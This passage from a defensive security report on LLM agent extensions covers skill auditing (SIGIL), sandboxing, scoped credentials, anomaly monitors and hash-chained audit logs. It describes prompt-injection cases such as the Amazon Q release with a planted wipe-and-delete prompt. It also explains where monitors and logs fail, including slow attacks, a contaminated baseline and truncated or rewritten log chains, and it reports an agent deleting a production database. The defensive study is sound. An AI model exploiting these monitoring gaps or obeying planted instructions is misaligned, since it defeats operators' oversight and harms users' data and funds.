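Neither a signature nor a pin proves that the files an agent loads are the ones that a reviewer approved. Shen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills*, propose a system called SIGIL that does:

1. A developer submits a skill with a manifest, which lists the tools and data it needs and the limits on its behaviour. SIGIL computes an identifier, *H*(content ‖ developer ‖ previous version ‖ timestamp), where *H* is a hash function and ‖ joins the items together.
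2. At least five auditors review the skill, each with a method of their own choice. An auditor's vote counts for more if the auditor has a good record. SIGIL approves the skill if "safe" votes carry at least 60% of the weight, leaving out abstentions.
3. SIGIL stores the approved skill, or only its hash, in a registry where nobody can alter an entry without detection. The manifest and the audit report go in with it. A new version needs a new audit, and the old one stays available in the meantime.
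4. When the agent requests a skill, a loader fetches it from the registry, or hashes the local copy and compares the result with the registry's record. It then checks the manifest against the user's own permissions. Only after both checks does the skill enter the model's context.

The model can select which skill to load but cannot skip the loader's check. A company can keep a private skill, such as one for matching invoices, on its own machine and register only the skill's hash.

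The team altered 50 clean skills in five ways each, and the loader blocked all 250 altered copies. A hash comparison should catch every such change, so this result mainly confirms that the software works. The team also submitted the altered skills openly as new versions, and the audit rejected 95.1% of them. The remaining dozen or so would have entered the registry with a valid record, and the loader would then have accepted them every time. SIGIL thus guarantees that the agent gets what the auditors approved, but its protection against malicious skills depends on how well the audit detects them.

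Loading a skill took 52 to 158 milliseconds on average, depending on the type of registry, and the local checks took at most half a millisecond of that.

The audit also depends on its incentives. Auditors put down a deposit, and one who votes against the majority loses twice the base reward. Shen and colleagues show that honest voting pays best if the other auditors vote truthfully. But an auditor who is alone in reporting a hidden problem loses money at once, and may not recover all of it even if a later review proves them right. This could discourage auditors from reporting problems the others missed, which is when their votes matter most.

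SIGIL assumes that an attacker cannot replace the loader, but a malicious plugin might be able to if the loader runs inside a local harness. SIGIL also would not stop AIR's trick, because the skill's own files never changed and would have passed the hash check. A publisher can prevent this by copying the linked instructions into the package, where reviewers will read them and the hash will cover them. The package then needs a new release and a new audit whenever the instructions go out of date.

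### Permissions depend on where an extension runs

NVIDIA tells its reviewers to check that a skill's header declares any use of the network, the shell, files, environment variables and MCP servers, and that the skill's purpose justifies each one. Reviewers can compare the declaration with the code, but it doesn't restrict the skill until software enforces it. How well software can do that differs among the three kinds of extension.

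*Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) explains that the harness starts a local **MCP server** as a separate process and exchanges messages with it. The operating system can give that process its own sandbox, with access to only one folder and one internet address. But a separate process isn't automatically sandboxed, and Tal, of the security company Snyk, warns that an ordinary local server can reach the user's files, environment variables and internal network.

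A **skill** is harder to confine because its instructions enter the model's context and the agent carries them out with its own tools, rather than in a separate process. Security Boulevard's *The Half of Agent Security You’re Not Governing* (2026), which also draws on Noma's white paper, notes that a security team can see a skill load but cannot trace a later deletion to a particular instruction in it. The operating system also cannot distinguish a file the agent opens because of the skill from one it opens for the user, so a sandbox for the skill has to cover everything the agent does while the skill is loaded.

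A **plugin** runs inside the harness, so a sandbox around both still leaves it free to misuse whatever the harness holds.

| | Skill | Local MCP server | Plugin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it acts | In the model's context, and through the agent's tools | In its own process | Inside the harness |
| What a defender can record | The agent's actions, but not which instruction caused them | Every call and result | Only what the plugin leaves unaltered, unless the record is made outside the harness |
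| Smallest practical sandbox | The agent's tools | The server | The whole harness |

SIGIL offers a partial solution for skills. When an agent loads several at once, it can freely use only the permissions that all their manifests share. Any other permission needs the user's explicit authorisation. Suppose the invoice-matching skill declares the mailbox and the ledger, and a payment skill declares the ledger and the bank. The assistant could then use the ledger freely but would need the bookkeeper's approval for the mailbox and the bank. This prevents one skill from using another's access without the user's knowledge. But two skills with no shared permissions would need approval for everything, which could lead to approval fatigue.

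Shen and colleagues tested this rule on 33 malicious skills and report that it stopped 90.2% of the attacks. However, they mention only one miss, which would make the figure 97%. They do not claim that the rule stops skills from influencing each other through shared text in the model's context.

### Credentials and network destinations

A sandbox keeps an extension away from resources it does not need, but the extension usually still needs a credential to do its work. Noma recommends credentials that belong to one user, cover only the task and expire, instead of a shared account with broad access. If the server that looks up purchase orders holds a token that can only read this month's orders and expires on Friday evening, an attacker who steals the token can read those orders until then but cannot use it for anything else.

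If the sandbox permits connections only to listed addresses, an extension cannot send data to an unlisted server, and the agent cannot fetch instructions from one. Such a list would have stopped AIR's skill from reaching its replacement page, unless someone had added the address because the skill requested it.

A list of approved destinations doesn't stop data from leaving through one that an attacker can also use. Help Net Security describes two such cases. In ContextCrush, data left through GitHub, and in ForcedLeak, it left through a domain still on the software company Salesforce's approved list. A coding agent can hardly work without GitHub, but a gateway that reads the agent's requests can apply narrower rules than an address list, such as allowing it to write only to the company's own projects. The list also needs regular pruning because an approved domain can change hands.

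### Why permissions have to be judged together

An office assistant may have one extension that reads email, another that reads the ledger and a third that sends messages. Each is reasonable for its purpose, but together they could let a stranger obtain the ledger by emailing the assistant instructions to read it and send it back. A company that reviews the extensions one at a time can approve all three without considering how they could be combined.

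Among popular MCP servers that can communicate with the outside, Noma found that half also take in untrusted content and have access to sensitive data, so a single server often supplies everything an attacker needs. This combination seems rarer in skills. Firmis Labs, a small security company, scanned 40,059 skills on ClawHub and found only 27 that combined all three by themselves. The two studies used different methods, which may explain part of the gap. The low count for skills is still not very reassuring, because an agent that loads a skill usually has other tools that can supply the missing parts.

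The review should therefore cover everything an agent can use in one session. The company can list these items in an agent bill of materials and mark which ones bring in untrusted input, give access to sensitive data or allow outside communication. If one agent has all three, the company can split the work between two agents. The first reads the supplier emails and can pass on only an invoice number and an amount. The second uses the ledger and never sees the emails.

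Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" turns this into a limit. Without human supervision, an agent should have at most two of three properties: untrusted input, access to sensitive data, and the ability to change things or communicate with the outside. Security Boulevard argues that the rule doesn't cover destruction, because an agent can destroy data without communicating with the outside and sometimes without an attacker, as when Replit's agent deleted a production database by mistake. The criticism is partly unfair, since the rule's third property already includes changing things. But the rule was meant to limit prompt injection, and it cannot protect a database from an agent's own mistakes.

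Noma found that 60% of the MCP servers and 57% of the skills it examined can change state or data. Some tools need this ability, such as one that pays invoices, so having it is not evidence of bad design. But it means a company needs to ask how much damage each agent could do alone, as well as which combinations could leak data. Noma advises weighing what the agent can do together with how much it decides without a person and whose permissions it uses.

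### Extensions in code editors and browsers

Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant that runs as an extension in editors such as Visual Studio Code. In July 2025, AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) disclosed that an attacker had put malicious code into an official release. The extension's build configuration contained a GitHub token with broader access than necessary. The attacker used the token to add the code to the extension's public repository, and the build process automatically included it in version 1.84.0.

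Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217* says the code was supposed to call Amazon Q's command-line program when the extension started. Security Boulevard says the planted prompt told the agent to wipe the local files and delete the user's cloud resources. AWS inspected the code and found that a syntax error had stopped it from running, so it changed nothing in any customer's environment, although some accounts of the incident read as if the deletions had happened. AWS revoked the token, withdrew the release, published version 1.85.0 and told users to remove the old one.

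The protections would have helped in different ways here and in AIR's demonstration, if the Amazon Q code had worked:

| Protection | AIR's skill | Amazon Q 1.84.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher signing | No help, because the files never changed | No help if the build process signs every release |
| Version pinning | No help | Protects users who stay on an earlier version |
| Binding to the reviewed content | No help unless the package includes the linked page | Helps if a reviewer notices the new code |
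| Sandbox | Limits the files that the script can reach | Limits the files that the agent can delete |
| Scoped credentials | Limit the accounts that the script can use | Limit the cloud resources that the agent can delete |
| Network limits | Block the page if its address is not on the list | Cannot prevent local deletions |

An editor extension that contains no agent can still threaten one, since it often runs with the developer's own access and can reach the same tokens and settings files. In May 2026, a GitHub employee installed a compromised version of Nx Console, an extension for Visual Studio Code, and attackers used it to copy internal code repositories. Help Net Security's *TeamPCP breached GitHub’s internal codebase via poisoned VS Code extension* (2026) reports that the attackers claimed about 3,800 repositories, which GitHub called consistent with its findings so far. According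 to The Hacker News' *GitHub Internal Repositories Breached via Malicious Nx Console VS Code Extension* (2026), someone had first hacked the computer of a member of the Nx team, so a company that checked only the publisher's identity would have trusted the release.

An attack can also come from the project a developer opens. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes a flaw, since fixed, that let a malicious project run commands through the Amazon Q plugins once the user had trusted the project.

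Browser extensions pose a similar risk to agents that work in a browser. An extension with permission to read and change web pages can alter the text the agent reads or the account number it types into a payment form. The simplest precaution is to give the agent its own browser profile with no extensions or saved passwords.

### Containment before detection

CertiK's *Skill Scanning Is Not a Security Boundary* argues that companies wrongly prioritize scanning over containment. Some dangerous skills will always pass review, so the platform should limit what they can do and use scanning only to reduce how many arrive. CertiK, a security company, compares this with Apple, which reviews the apps in its store but also confines each one on the phone. OpenClaw's sandbox was optional. CertiK recommends making it the default for third-party skills and enforcing separate permissions for each skill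 while it runs.

In March 2026, CertiK installed a deliberately vulnerable skill from ClawHub with no meaningful warning and used it to run a command on the test machine. ClawHub has since added checks, but marketplace checks do not confine a skill once it is on the user's computer. CertiK offers its own skill scanner, so it has no obvious commercial reason to understate the value of scanning.

CertiK also concedes that people switch off a sandbox that breaks too many skills or interrupts them too often. Containment sometimes blocks legitimate work, and CertiK does not report how often. Permissions are also harder to enforce for each skill than for each phone app, because multiple skills act through the same agent.

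A contained extension can still misuse the access it needs. Containment works well for a unit converter, which needs no files, credentials or network. But the MCP server that links the office assistant to the bank needs a payment token and a connection to the bank, and it would be useless in a sandbox that blocked either one. If that server became malicious, it could send Friday's payment to a different account and report to the assistant that the supplier had received the money.

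The company has to catch that outside the extension. The bank can refuse payments to any payee that the bookkeeper has not registered with it directly, and a separate program can compare the bank's statement with the ledger. The few extensions of this kind also deserve the most effort on scanning and version control. For the rest, effort is probably better spent on a tight sandbox, which still works when the scan was wrong.

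## How is unusual behaviour detected?

An extension that needs the bank's payment tool can misuse it without leaving its sandbox or exceeding its permissions. Anomaly detection is meant to catch this misuse. It compares what an agent does with a record of normal behaviour, called a baseline, and raises an alarm when the two differ too much.

A monitor can raise an alarm for three kinds of reason:

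- **A known attack pattern.** The office assistant contacts an address on a list of malicious servers. The alarm is probably real, but a new attack won't be on the list.
- **A broken rule.** The assistant tries to pay a new account without the bookkeeper's approval. Whatever the cause, someone has to deal with it.
- **An anomaly.** The assistant normally reads about 30 invoices on a Friday, but it opens 900 old ones on a Tuesday night. This could be an attack, a fault or an audit that nobody mentioned to the security team.

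An anomaly is the weakest evidence of harm, but it can reveal an attack that nobody anticipated.

### Which signals help

| Signal | What would stand out in the invoice run |
|---|---|
| Tool order | Sending a file outside straight after reading an invoice |
| Arguments | A payment of 18,400 euros to a supplier who usually bills about 900 |
| Destinations | A first connection to a file-sharing site |
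| Data volume | An upload of 200 megabytes from a task that normally sends a few kilobytes |
| Timing | Payments at three in the morning |
| Credentials | Use of the payroll token |
| Denied requests | Ten refusals in a row as the agent tries one route after another |

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) measured how much using the contents of tool calls improves detection. The main test used 605 harmless sessions and 3,797 attacked ones. Zavrak compared detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen attacked session a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

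A detector that used tool names, response lengths and a hash of the arguments scored only 0.64. When it used the text of the arguments and responses instead, it scored 0.917, catching 76.9% of attacked sessions and flagging 10.7% of harmless ones. But it caught only 37% of attacks that changed only the arguments, such as swapping the account number in a payment.

The order of an agent's tool calls can look more informative than it is. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) tested a single rule that flags any session in which the agent looks something up in memory before sending an email. The rule caught 98% of successful attacks and reached an AUROC of 0.956, but the comparison sessions were failed attacks. The rule could not separate attacks from harmless work, presumably because ordinary agents also look things up before sending emails.

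### Scoring a sequence of actions

A simple sequence model counts how often each action follows another. Suppose the logs contain 1,000 cases in which the assistant has just read an invoice. The surprise score of the next action is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is its probability:

| Next action | Cases | Probability | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update ledger | 900 | 90% | 0.15 bits |
| Look up supplier | 80 | 8% | 3.6 bits |
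| Email supplier | 19 | 1.9% | 5.7 bits |
| Send file outside | 1 | 0.1% | 10 bits |

Each extra bit means the action is half as likely. Because the scores are logarithms, adding them amounts to multiplying the probabilities, so the sum measures how unlikely the whole sequence is under the model.

This model scores each action using only the action before it. It would give a payment the same score whether or not the assistant had opened a suspicious email three steps earlier. A model that used more of the preceding actions could distinguish the two cases, but it would need far more data, since most long sequences occur rarely or never.

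A high score doesn't show that an action is harmful. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI risk, gives an example in which a medical assistant answers confidently without a source. The model gives such answers a 4% probability, and the resulting score exceeds the alarm threshold. If that probability is right, the monitor would raise an alarm on 4% of these queries even when nothing had changed.

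### From scores to an alarm

A detector can add up scores over a session to catch several mildly odd steps. But a plain sum would eventually raise an alarm in any long session. The cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, avoids this by subtracting an allowance at each step and never letting the total fall below zero:

*new total* = max(0, *old total* + *surprise* − *allowance*)

The allowance is roughly the score of a normal step. Corll (2026), in *Amplify, Don't Create*, uses the median score of harmless events. With an allowance of 1 bit and an alarm at 8, three sessions would develop like this:

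| Session | Surprise at each step | Running total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One slightly odd step | 0.15, 3.6, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 | 0, 2.6, 1.8, 0.9, 0.1, 0 | No alarm |
| Several mildly odd steps | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 2, 4, 6, 8 | Alarm at the fourth step |
| One very odd step | 0.15, 10 | 0, 9 | Alarm at the second step |

Corll found that accumulating scores across steps helps only if harmful steps already score somewhat higher than harmless ones. If the detector scores both alike, there is no difference to add up. The experiments were very small, but the same conclusion follows from the method's arithmetic.

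A company can set the threshold by running the detector on harmless sessions left out of the baseline and choosing a total that few of them exceed. If its agents run 1,000 sessions a day and it can tolerate one false alarm a day, it needs the total that 1 harmless session in 1,000 exceeds. Estimating that total reliably takes several thousand harmless sessions.

A higher threshold reduces false alarms but also delays detection. *SafeDream* (2026) uses CUSUM to detect attacks spread over a conversation and cites a proof that CUSUM minimises this delay for a given false-alarm rate. The proof assumes idealised data, which an agent's steps are unlikely to match.

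Slow detection can miss a failure if the session ends soon after the failure begins. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) monitored live agents for signs such as slow responses, errors, retries and drift from the task. At the same false-alarm budget, its monitor detected 57% of failures in runs that typically continued for eight steps after the failure began, and 38% in runs that continued for four.

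### Judging a finished run by the agent's purpose

A language model can also review a finished run and judge whether it served its purpose, without any record of past behaviour. **AlignmentCheck**, the goal check in Meta's *LlamaFirewall*, gives a model the user's request and the steps so far, and the model judges whether the newest step serves a different aim.

Copty and colleagues compared AlignmentCheck with a monitor that uses their Intent Profile, the structured description of an agent's job. They ran GPT-4o agents through AgentDojo without defences, which produced 10,536 usable runs. Attacks succeeded in 2,480 runs and failed in 7,959, and the other 97 contained no attack.

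Every monitor also used GPT-4o. Each received the request, the tool calls and their results, the final answer and the changes to the simulation, and returned a score from 0 to 1.

| Monitor | AUROC | Recall at a cut-off of 0.5 | Share of alarms that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent Profile | 0.949 | 93.3% | 75.9% |
| AlignmentCheck | 0.909 | 91.2% | 95.9% |
| Raw agent configuration | 0.897 | 91.4% | 68.4% |
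| No added context | 0.843 | 70.1% | 65.3% |

The profile-based monitor ranked the runs best, but the published figures imply that at the 0.5 cut-off it flagged about 9% of the runs in which no attack succeeded, compared with about 1% for AlignmentCheck. A higher cut-off would probably reduce these false alarms, and Copty and colleagues report that the profile-based monitor did better than the others at most settings.

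Only 1.2% of the runs without a successful attack were ordinary work. The experiment therefore mostly measures how well a monitor distinguishes successful attacks from failed ones, which is useful to an investigator. It provides little evidence about how often the monitor would interrupt ordinary work such as bookkeeping.

### Why AUROC does not predict false alarms

AUROC summarises a detector's ranking over every possible threshold, including many that no company would use. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) tested monitors that read a model's internal activity. The monitor that ranked runs best caught no harmful cases when limited to a 5% false-positive rate, and caught about 10.5% of them when the limit was raised to 10%.

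AUROC also does not account for how rare attacks are. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) calculates how several detectors would perform if 2% of sessions were hijacked. One detector, with an AUROC of 0.879, a recall of 77% and a false-positive rate of 19%, would raise 12.2 false alarms for every real one.

The result also depended on which harmless sessions were in the test. If they were all ordinary, 11.7% of that detector's alarms would be real, compared with 3.9% if they were all chosen to resemble attacks.

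Abbasi and colleagues also tested AlignmentCheck, using its original yes-or-no decision and Llama 3.3 70B as the model. Its AUROC on AgentDojo was 0.930, higher than the 0.909 that Copty and colleagues measured, but it flagged 17.3% of harmless runs. If 2% of runs were hijacked, fewer than one in ten alarms would be real. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, about a third of alarms would be real on AgentDojo, but only about one in twenty on a second benchmark.

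A review of eleven earlier evaluations of detectors for unusual behaviour found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases, and that no evaluation varied that share. A company can therefore learn little from high published scores on these tests about how many alarms it would have to investigate.

### What production systems have shown

There is little evidence from real deployments. The largest production study covered here, *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), describes ten months of monitoring at Uber. The system reached more than 7,200 computers and processed over 10,000 agent sessions a day. A sensor on each computer collects prompts, reasoning and tool calls from coding agents' logs once an hour. One language model screens every session. A second investigates the suspicious ones and can look up a tool's source code, company policies and known attack techniques.

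Uber's analysts judged 34% of the alerts real and 49% false. The other 17% correctly flagged activity without malicious intent, mostly by the company's own security testers. Many false alarms came from complicated but harmless sessions, such as those analysing a large codebase.

When attacks are rare, it is a good result if about half of the alerts are real. But the share of alerts that are real gives neither the recall nor the false-positive rate. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) makes a similar point about the share of requests that a production system blocks, which can't be turned into an error rate without independently checking a sample of cases.

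On the Uber team's own benchmark, the system caught 28 of 42 attacks (67%) and flagged none of 260 harmless tasks. LlamaFirewall caught 8 attacks and flagged 40 harmless tasks. With only 260 harmless tasks tested, the system's true false-positive rate could still be about 1%, which would mean around 100 false alarms a day at Uber's volume.

Most of the real alerts involved exposed passwords and access tokens, which had often left the company before anyone saw the alert. So Uber added a hook that checks each prompt for credentials before it is sent. It flagged 212 credentials, of which 206 were real. The hook looks for recognisable text, so its success supports pattern matching rather than learned baselines.

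The evidence for learned baselines comes from simulations. In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, Shavit (2026) combined AgentDojo tasks into sessions for 12 imaginary users, because the available company logs varied too little to use. The baselines recorded how often the agent used each tool, how much the arguments varied and how calls were spaced in time. Shavit compared the baselines with a plan check, which tests each call against a plan written from the user's request. Every method had a 5% false-positive rate, so random flagging would catch 5% of harmful events.

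| Attack | Baseline from earlier sessions | Baseline from the current session | Plan check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted text hijacks the agent | 7% | 11% | 76% |
| Another person takes over the session | 24% | 12% | 5% |
| Behaviour shifts gradually | 13% | 15% | 5% |

The plan check was far better than a baseline of past behaviour at detecting prompt injection. It failed against a takeover because the intruder writes the requests, so the plan fits what the intruder wants. The baseline can help detect a takeover, although it still missed about three quarters of the events.

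The hijacked runs came from GPT-4o, an old model that is easy to mislead. When Shavit tried the same kind of attack on GPT-5.2, the model followed none of the 20 planted instructions. Newer agents may also behave differently when an attack does succeed.

### When the baseline is missing or wrong

**New agents** have little history, so their early scores separate odd steps from normal ones poorly. Suppose the assistant has read ten invoices and updated the ledger after nine of them, and there are 20 possible next actions. A common way to avoid zero probabilities is to add one to every count. An action the assistant has never taken then scores 4.9 bits, and the usual one scores 1.6. With 1,000 cases in the same proportions, the scores would be about 10 bits and 0.2.

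Short sessions cause a similar problem. Shavit's current-session baseline starts scoring at the twentieth event, so in sessions of about 20 calls it covered only 10% of events.

*Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) instead compares a run with other agents' runs, or each document with the others in the same run. On its first Friday, the assistant's monitor could flag an invoice that took 40 calls when the others took five. This comparison would not reveal a fault that affects every invoice equally.

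A legitimate change of task can look like an attack. At the end of the year, the bookkeeper may ask the assistant to send the ledger to an outside accountant, and sending it scores 10 bits. A separate baseline for each type of task would help, as would checking the request before raising an alarm.

New extensions also change what normal behaviour looks like. When Abbasi and colleagues hid all the tool names from one sequence detector, its false-positive rate rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. The rate stayed between 5% and 7% for a version trained with some names missing. A company should therefore retest its detection threshold after installing new tools.

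**Slow attacks** spread small steps over days or weeks. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) argues that existing defences miss these attacks because they examine only one session at a time. It cites an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Over many sessions, the attackers persuaded an agent that it was doing authorised security testing, and the agent then did 80–90% of the work. A monitor can keep some totals across sessions, such as the amount of data sent to each destination in a month.

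Even a single small change to an agent's own files is hard to classify as legitimate or malicious. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (Chen, Denis and colleagues, 2026) found that broad detectors in the operating system flagged much legitimate activity, while more selective ones covered only some of the attacks. Building a separate baseline for each kind of work helped only modestly.

**An attack already in the baseline** looks normal. If a malicious skill had sent files outside in 50 of the 1,000 recorded cases, that action would score 4.3 bits instead of 10 and would no longer trigger the alarm by itself. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) studies this kind of contamination in industrial equipment. It keeps the data for setting the threshold clean, but warns that this may be optimistic because the same error could affect both that data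 and the baseline.

As with settings, if the baseline is updated often, a slow attack can gradually become part of it. A company can limit this by having someone review rare actions before they are added to the baseline, and by comparing each new version with one from several months earlier.

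## What should the audit log record?

An alarm shows that something looked wrong, and someone then has to find out what happened. An audit log is a lasting record of each request, tool call and decision. Software outside the model should write it, usually at the hook or gateway that can block the call. The log has to answer six questions:

1. Who asked, and for what?
2. What had the agent read?
3. Which action did it propose?
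4. Which rule, model or person decided?
5. What ran?
6. What changed?

### One blocked payment

Suppose a forged invoice leads the office assistant to propose a payment to an account that isn't in the supplier register, and a rule blocks it. A useful entry would look like this:

| Field | Example | Use in an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence number | 42 | Reveals a missing entry |
| Time | 4 December 2026, 10:42:07 UTC | Places the event among others |
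| Session and trace ID | session-311, 4bf9… | Finds other records of the same request |
| Requester | Bookkeeper, "pay this week's invoices" | Who asked, and for what |
| Material read | Email 17 and memory note 5, with a hash of each | What could have influenced the agent |
| Agent and model | Office assistant 3.2, with the exact model version | Which software proposed the payment |
| Extension | Bank MCP server 2.4.1, with a hash of its package | Which code would have made the payment |
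| Proposed action | Pay 1,840 euros to the account ending 4471 | What the agent tried to do |
| Policy and rule | Payments policy 12, "account must match register" | What decided |
| Decision and approver | Deny, no approver | Whether a person was involved |
| Result | No call sent to the bank, ledger unchanged | What ran and what changed |
| Previous hash and own hash | 51ab…, e07d… | Reveals later changes to the log |

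If a similar invoice gets through three weeks later, the version fields will show whether the policy, the model or the bank server has changed since. An allowed payment needs one entry before the call and one after it. With only one entry, a crash during the call could leave no record of whether the money moved.

Microsoft's *AGT Audit and Compliance Specification*, a draft for the company's Agent Governance Toolkit, requires much less. Its basic entry needs only a time, an event type, an agent, an action and a decision. A fuller entry has optional fields for the policy version, the matched rule and the approver, but a company has to put the model and extension versions in a free-form data field.

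### Joining agent events to other records

An investigator may need to match a ledger write in the agent's log to an entry in the file server's log that shows only that a service account changed a file at 10:43. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, helps by giving all the steps of one request the same trace ID. Kovrr, a cyber-risk company, explains that each program passes the ID to the next. The bank probably won't store the company's trace ID, so the harness should also record the bank's payment reference.

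OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* vocabulary has standard names for the agent, the conversation, the tool call, its arguments and its result. It also has separate fields for the model the harness requested, such as "gpt-4", and the model that answered, such as "gpt-4-0613". An investigator needs to know which model answered, because a provider can change which version a general name refers to.

The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) gives the same names to the same things in security logs from different products, so a security team doesn't have to write a new translation for each. OWASP's *AOS tracing with OCSF* records a tool call as ordinary API activity, with the agent as the user and the MCP server as the service, so an analyst can search for the agent's activity alongside everyone else's. But the tool's arguments, the session and the model go into a section for data that OCSF doesn't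 define, where a standard query may not find them.

That gap is narrowing. According to AWS's *OCSF Achieves ITU Support*, version 1.8.0 of OCSF, released in March 2026, added standard fields for AI models and their messages, and the project has begun working with OpenTelemetry's maintainers to connect the two formats.

But the formats are still changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes to OpenTelemetry's AI fields in every release from 1.37 to 1.41. One change replaced the field that names the model's provider, so a search on the old field would miss newer events. Each entry should therefore record its format version.

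### How a hash chain exposes a change

An attacker who has taken over an agent may try to edit the log. A hash chain makes edits detectable by including the previous entry's hash in each new one:

*new hash* = *H*(*previous hash* ‖ *new event*)

As before, *H* is a hash function and ‖ joins the two items. With invented hashes, shortened to four characters, part of Friday's log might look like this:

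| Entry | Event | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | Assistant opens email 17 | 9c2e | 51ab |
| 42 | Rule blocks payment of 1,840 euros | 51ab | e07d |
| 43 | Assistant reports the block to the bookkeeper | e07d | 3f68 |

Suppose an intruder changes entry 42 to "bookkeeper approves payment". A checker recomputes its hash and gets b914, which does not match the stored e07d. If the intruder also replaces the stored hash with b914, entry 43 still contains e07d as its previous hash, so the check fails there instead. To hide the edit, the intruder has to recompute the hash of every later entry.

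An intruder who can rewrite the whole log can quickly recompute its hashes, because computing a hash requires no secret key. The resulting chain passes every check. Deleting entries from the end is even easier, because no hashes need to be recomputed. If the intruder deletes the last two entries of a 43-entry log, the hashes of the remaining 41 still match.

The company can detect both tricks by keeping a copy of the latest hash on a system the intruder can't reach. If it stored 3f68 elsewhere at 11:00, recomputing the hashes from either the rewritten log or the shortened one won't produce that value. Entries made since the last copy aren't protected, so a company that copies the hash once a day could lose a day's evidence.

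Even an outside copy of the log doesn't reveal an entry that was false when it was written. If a compromised harness pays a fraudster but records a payment to the supplier, the chain preserves the false entry. Detecting it requires an independent record, such as the bank's statement.

### Gaps in Microsoft's design

Microsoft's specification follows this scheme, but its hash covers only nine fields: the entry's ID, time, event type, agent, action, resource, data, outcome and previous hash. Microsoft warns that someone could alter the policy version, the approver or the separate hash of the action's arguments without breaking the chain, and it plans to cover these fields in version 1.1. The hash also omits the policy decision and the matched rule, which Microsoft doesn't list among the planned additions. Until the hash covers all of these fields, a company can copy their values into the data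 field, which is already hashed.

The specification allows for outside copies, but the current software doesn't make them. Its function for sending hashes to an external system only marks them as "local". A company has to arrange the copies itself.

Microsoft also requires a Merkle tree, which hashes the entries' hashes in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until a single root hash remains. To prove that one entry belongs to a log of a million, a company needs to hand over only that entry and about 20 hashes. An outside auditor can then check the entry against a trusted copy of the root without reading any other entries.

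Events can also disappear before they enter the chain. To avoid slowing the agent down, Microsoft's event processor holds up to 1,024 events in a queue by default and discards the oldest when the queue is full. An attacker who triggers many trivial events might push out an important one. If a central collector builds the chain from the events it receives, the chain will show no gap.

Microsoft proposes using sequential entry IDs to find missing entries, but the entry IDs it defines are random. A sequence number would work if the harness assigned it before queueing the event. The processor must count the events it drops, so a company can also raise an alarm whenever that count is above zero. For payments, it is safer to make the call only after the log has stored the entry.

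### Signatures on old logs

Anyone can recompute a hash, so an intruder can alter a log protected only by a plain hash chain and then rebuild the chain. Signing the hashes prevents this unless the intruder has the private key. The protection lasts only as long as the signature algorithm remains secure.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies did not name the algorithms, but said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards. Both companies are moving their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027.

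A company therefore can't tell from the announcement whether its log signatures are affected. It should be able to replace them regardless, because a log may outlast the algorithm that protects it. Each signature should include the names of its algorithm and key. Before retiring a signature algorithm, the company can sign the latest hash again with the new algorithm. Because the hashes are chained, that one signature covers all the earlier entries, as long as the hash function is still secure. If it isn't, the company has to hash the original entries again with a new function, which is possible only if it still has them.

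The US National Security Agency gave similar advice that week, telling operators of national security systems to list where they use digital signatures and to make sure they can replace algorithms, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. Fogel writes that the OWASP Agent Control Standard offers post-quantum signatures as an optional layer. Microsoft's specification requires SHA-256 for all hashes, and its entry format has no field for a signature or an algorithm name.

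### Passwords and private text

A log with enough detail to answer all six questions is also valuable to attackers. Huang notes that OpenClaw's session logs contain whole conversations and stay on disk indefinitely unless the user sets up rotation. OpenClaw redacts sensitive data by default, but if a user turns redaction off, the logs may contain passwords and access tokens.

Redaction removes or masks sensitive text before the harness stores it. The harness should always redact passwords and tokens, since an investigator needs to know which credential the agent used but not its value. Deciding what to redact from emails and prompts is harder. OpenObserve, which sells monitoring software, points out that diagnosing a bad response usually requires the prompt and the answer, which privacy rules tend to keep out of logs.

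| What the log keeps of email 17 | What an investigator can do | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | Read the planted line and rerun the step | Nothing, but a thief can read it too |
| Text with names and account numbers masked | Read the instruction | Which account it named |
| A hash | Confirm that a copy from the mailbox is what the agent read | The text, if no copy survives |
| Only the email's ID | See that the agent opened it | Proof of what it contained at the time |

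A plain hash can also leak short values. An intruder who knows the rest of a payment's details can try all 100 million eight-digit account numbers in minutes and see which one gives the recorded hash. A keyed hash, which mixes in a secret, prevents this as long as the secret is stored outside the log.

A reasonable compromise is to keep the full text in a separate encrypted store that few people can open, and to keep only its hash in the main log. Microsoft's specification supports parts of this by recommending encryption for sensitive fields and separate roles for reading and writing. It also forbids agents from writing directly to the log's storage.

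The compromise also makes deletion easier. Microsoft deletes entries after 90 days by default but keeps their hashes so that the chain stays linked. However, Microsoft's check recomputes each hash from the entry's contents, so it can't verify deleted entries. If the chained entry contains only a hash of the email, the company can delete the email and still verify the entry.

### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

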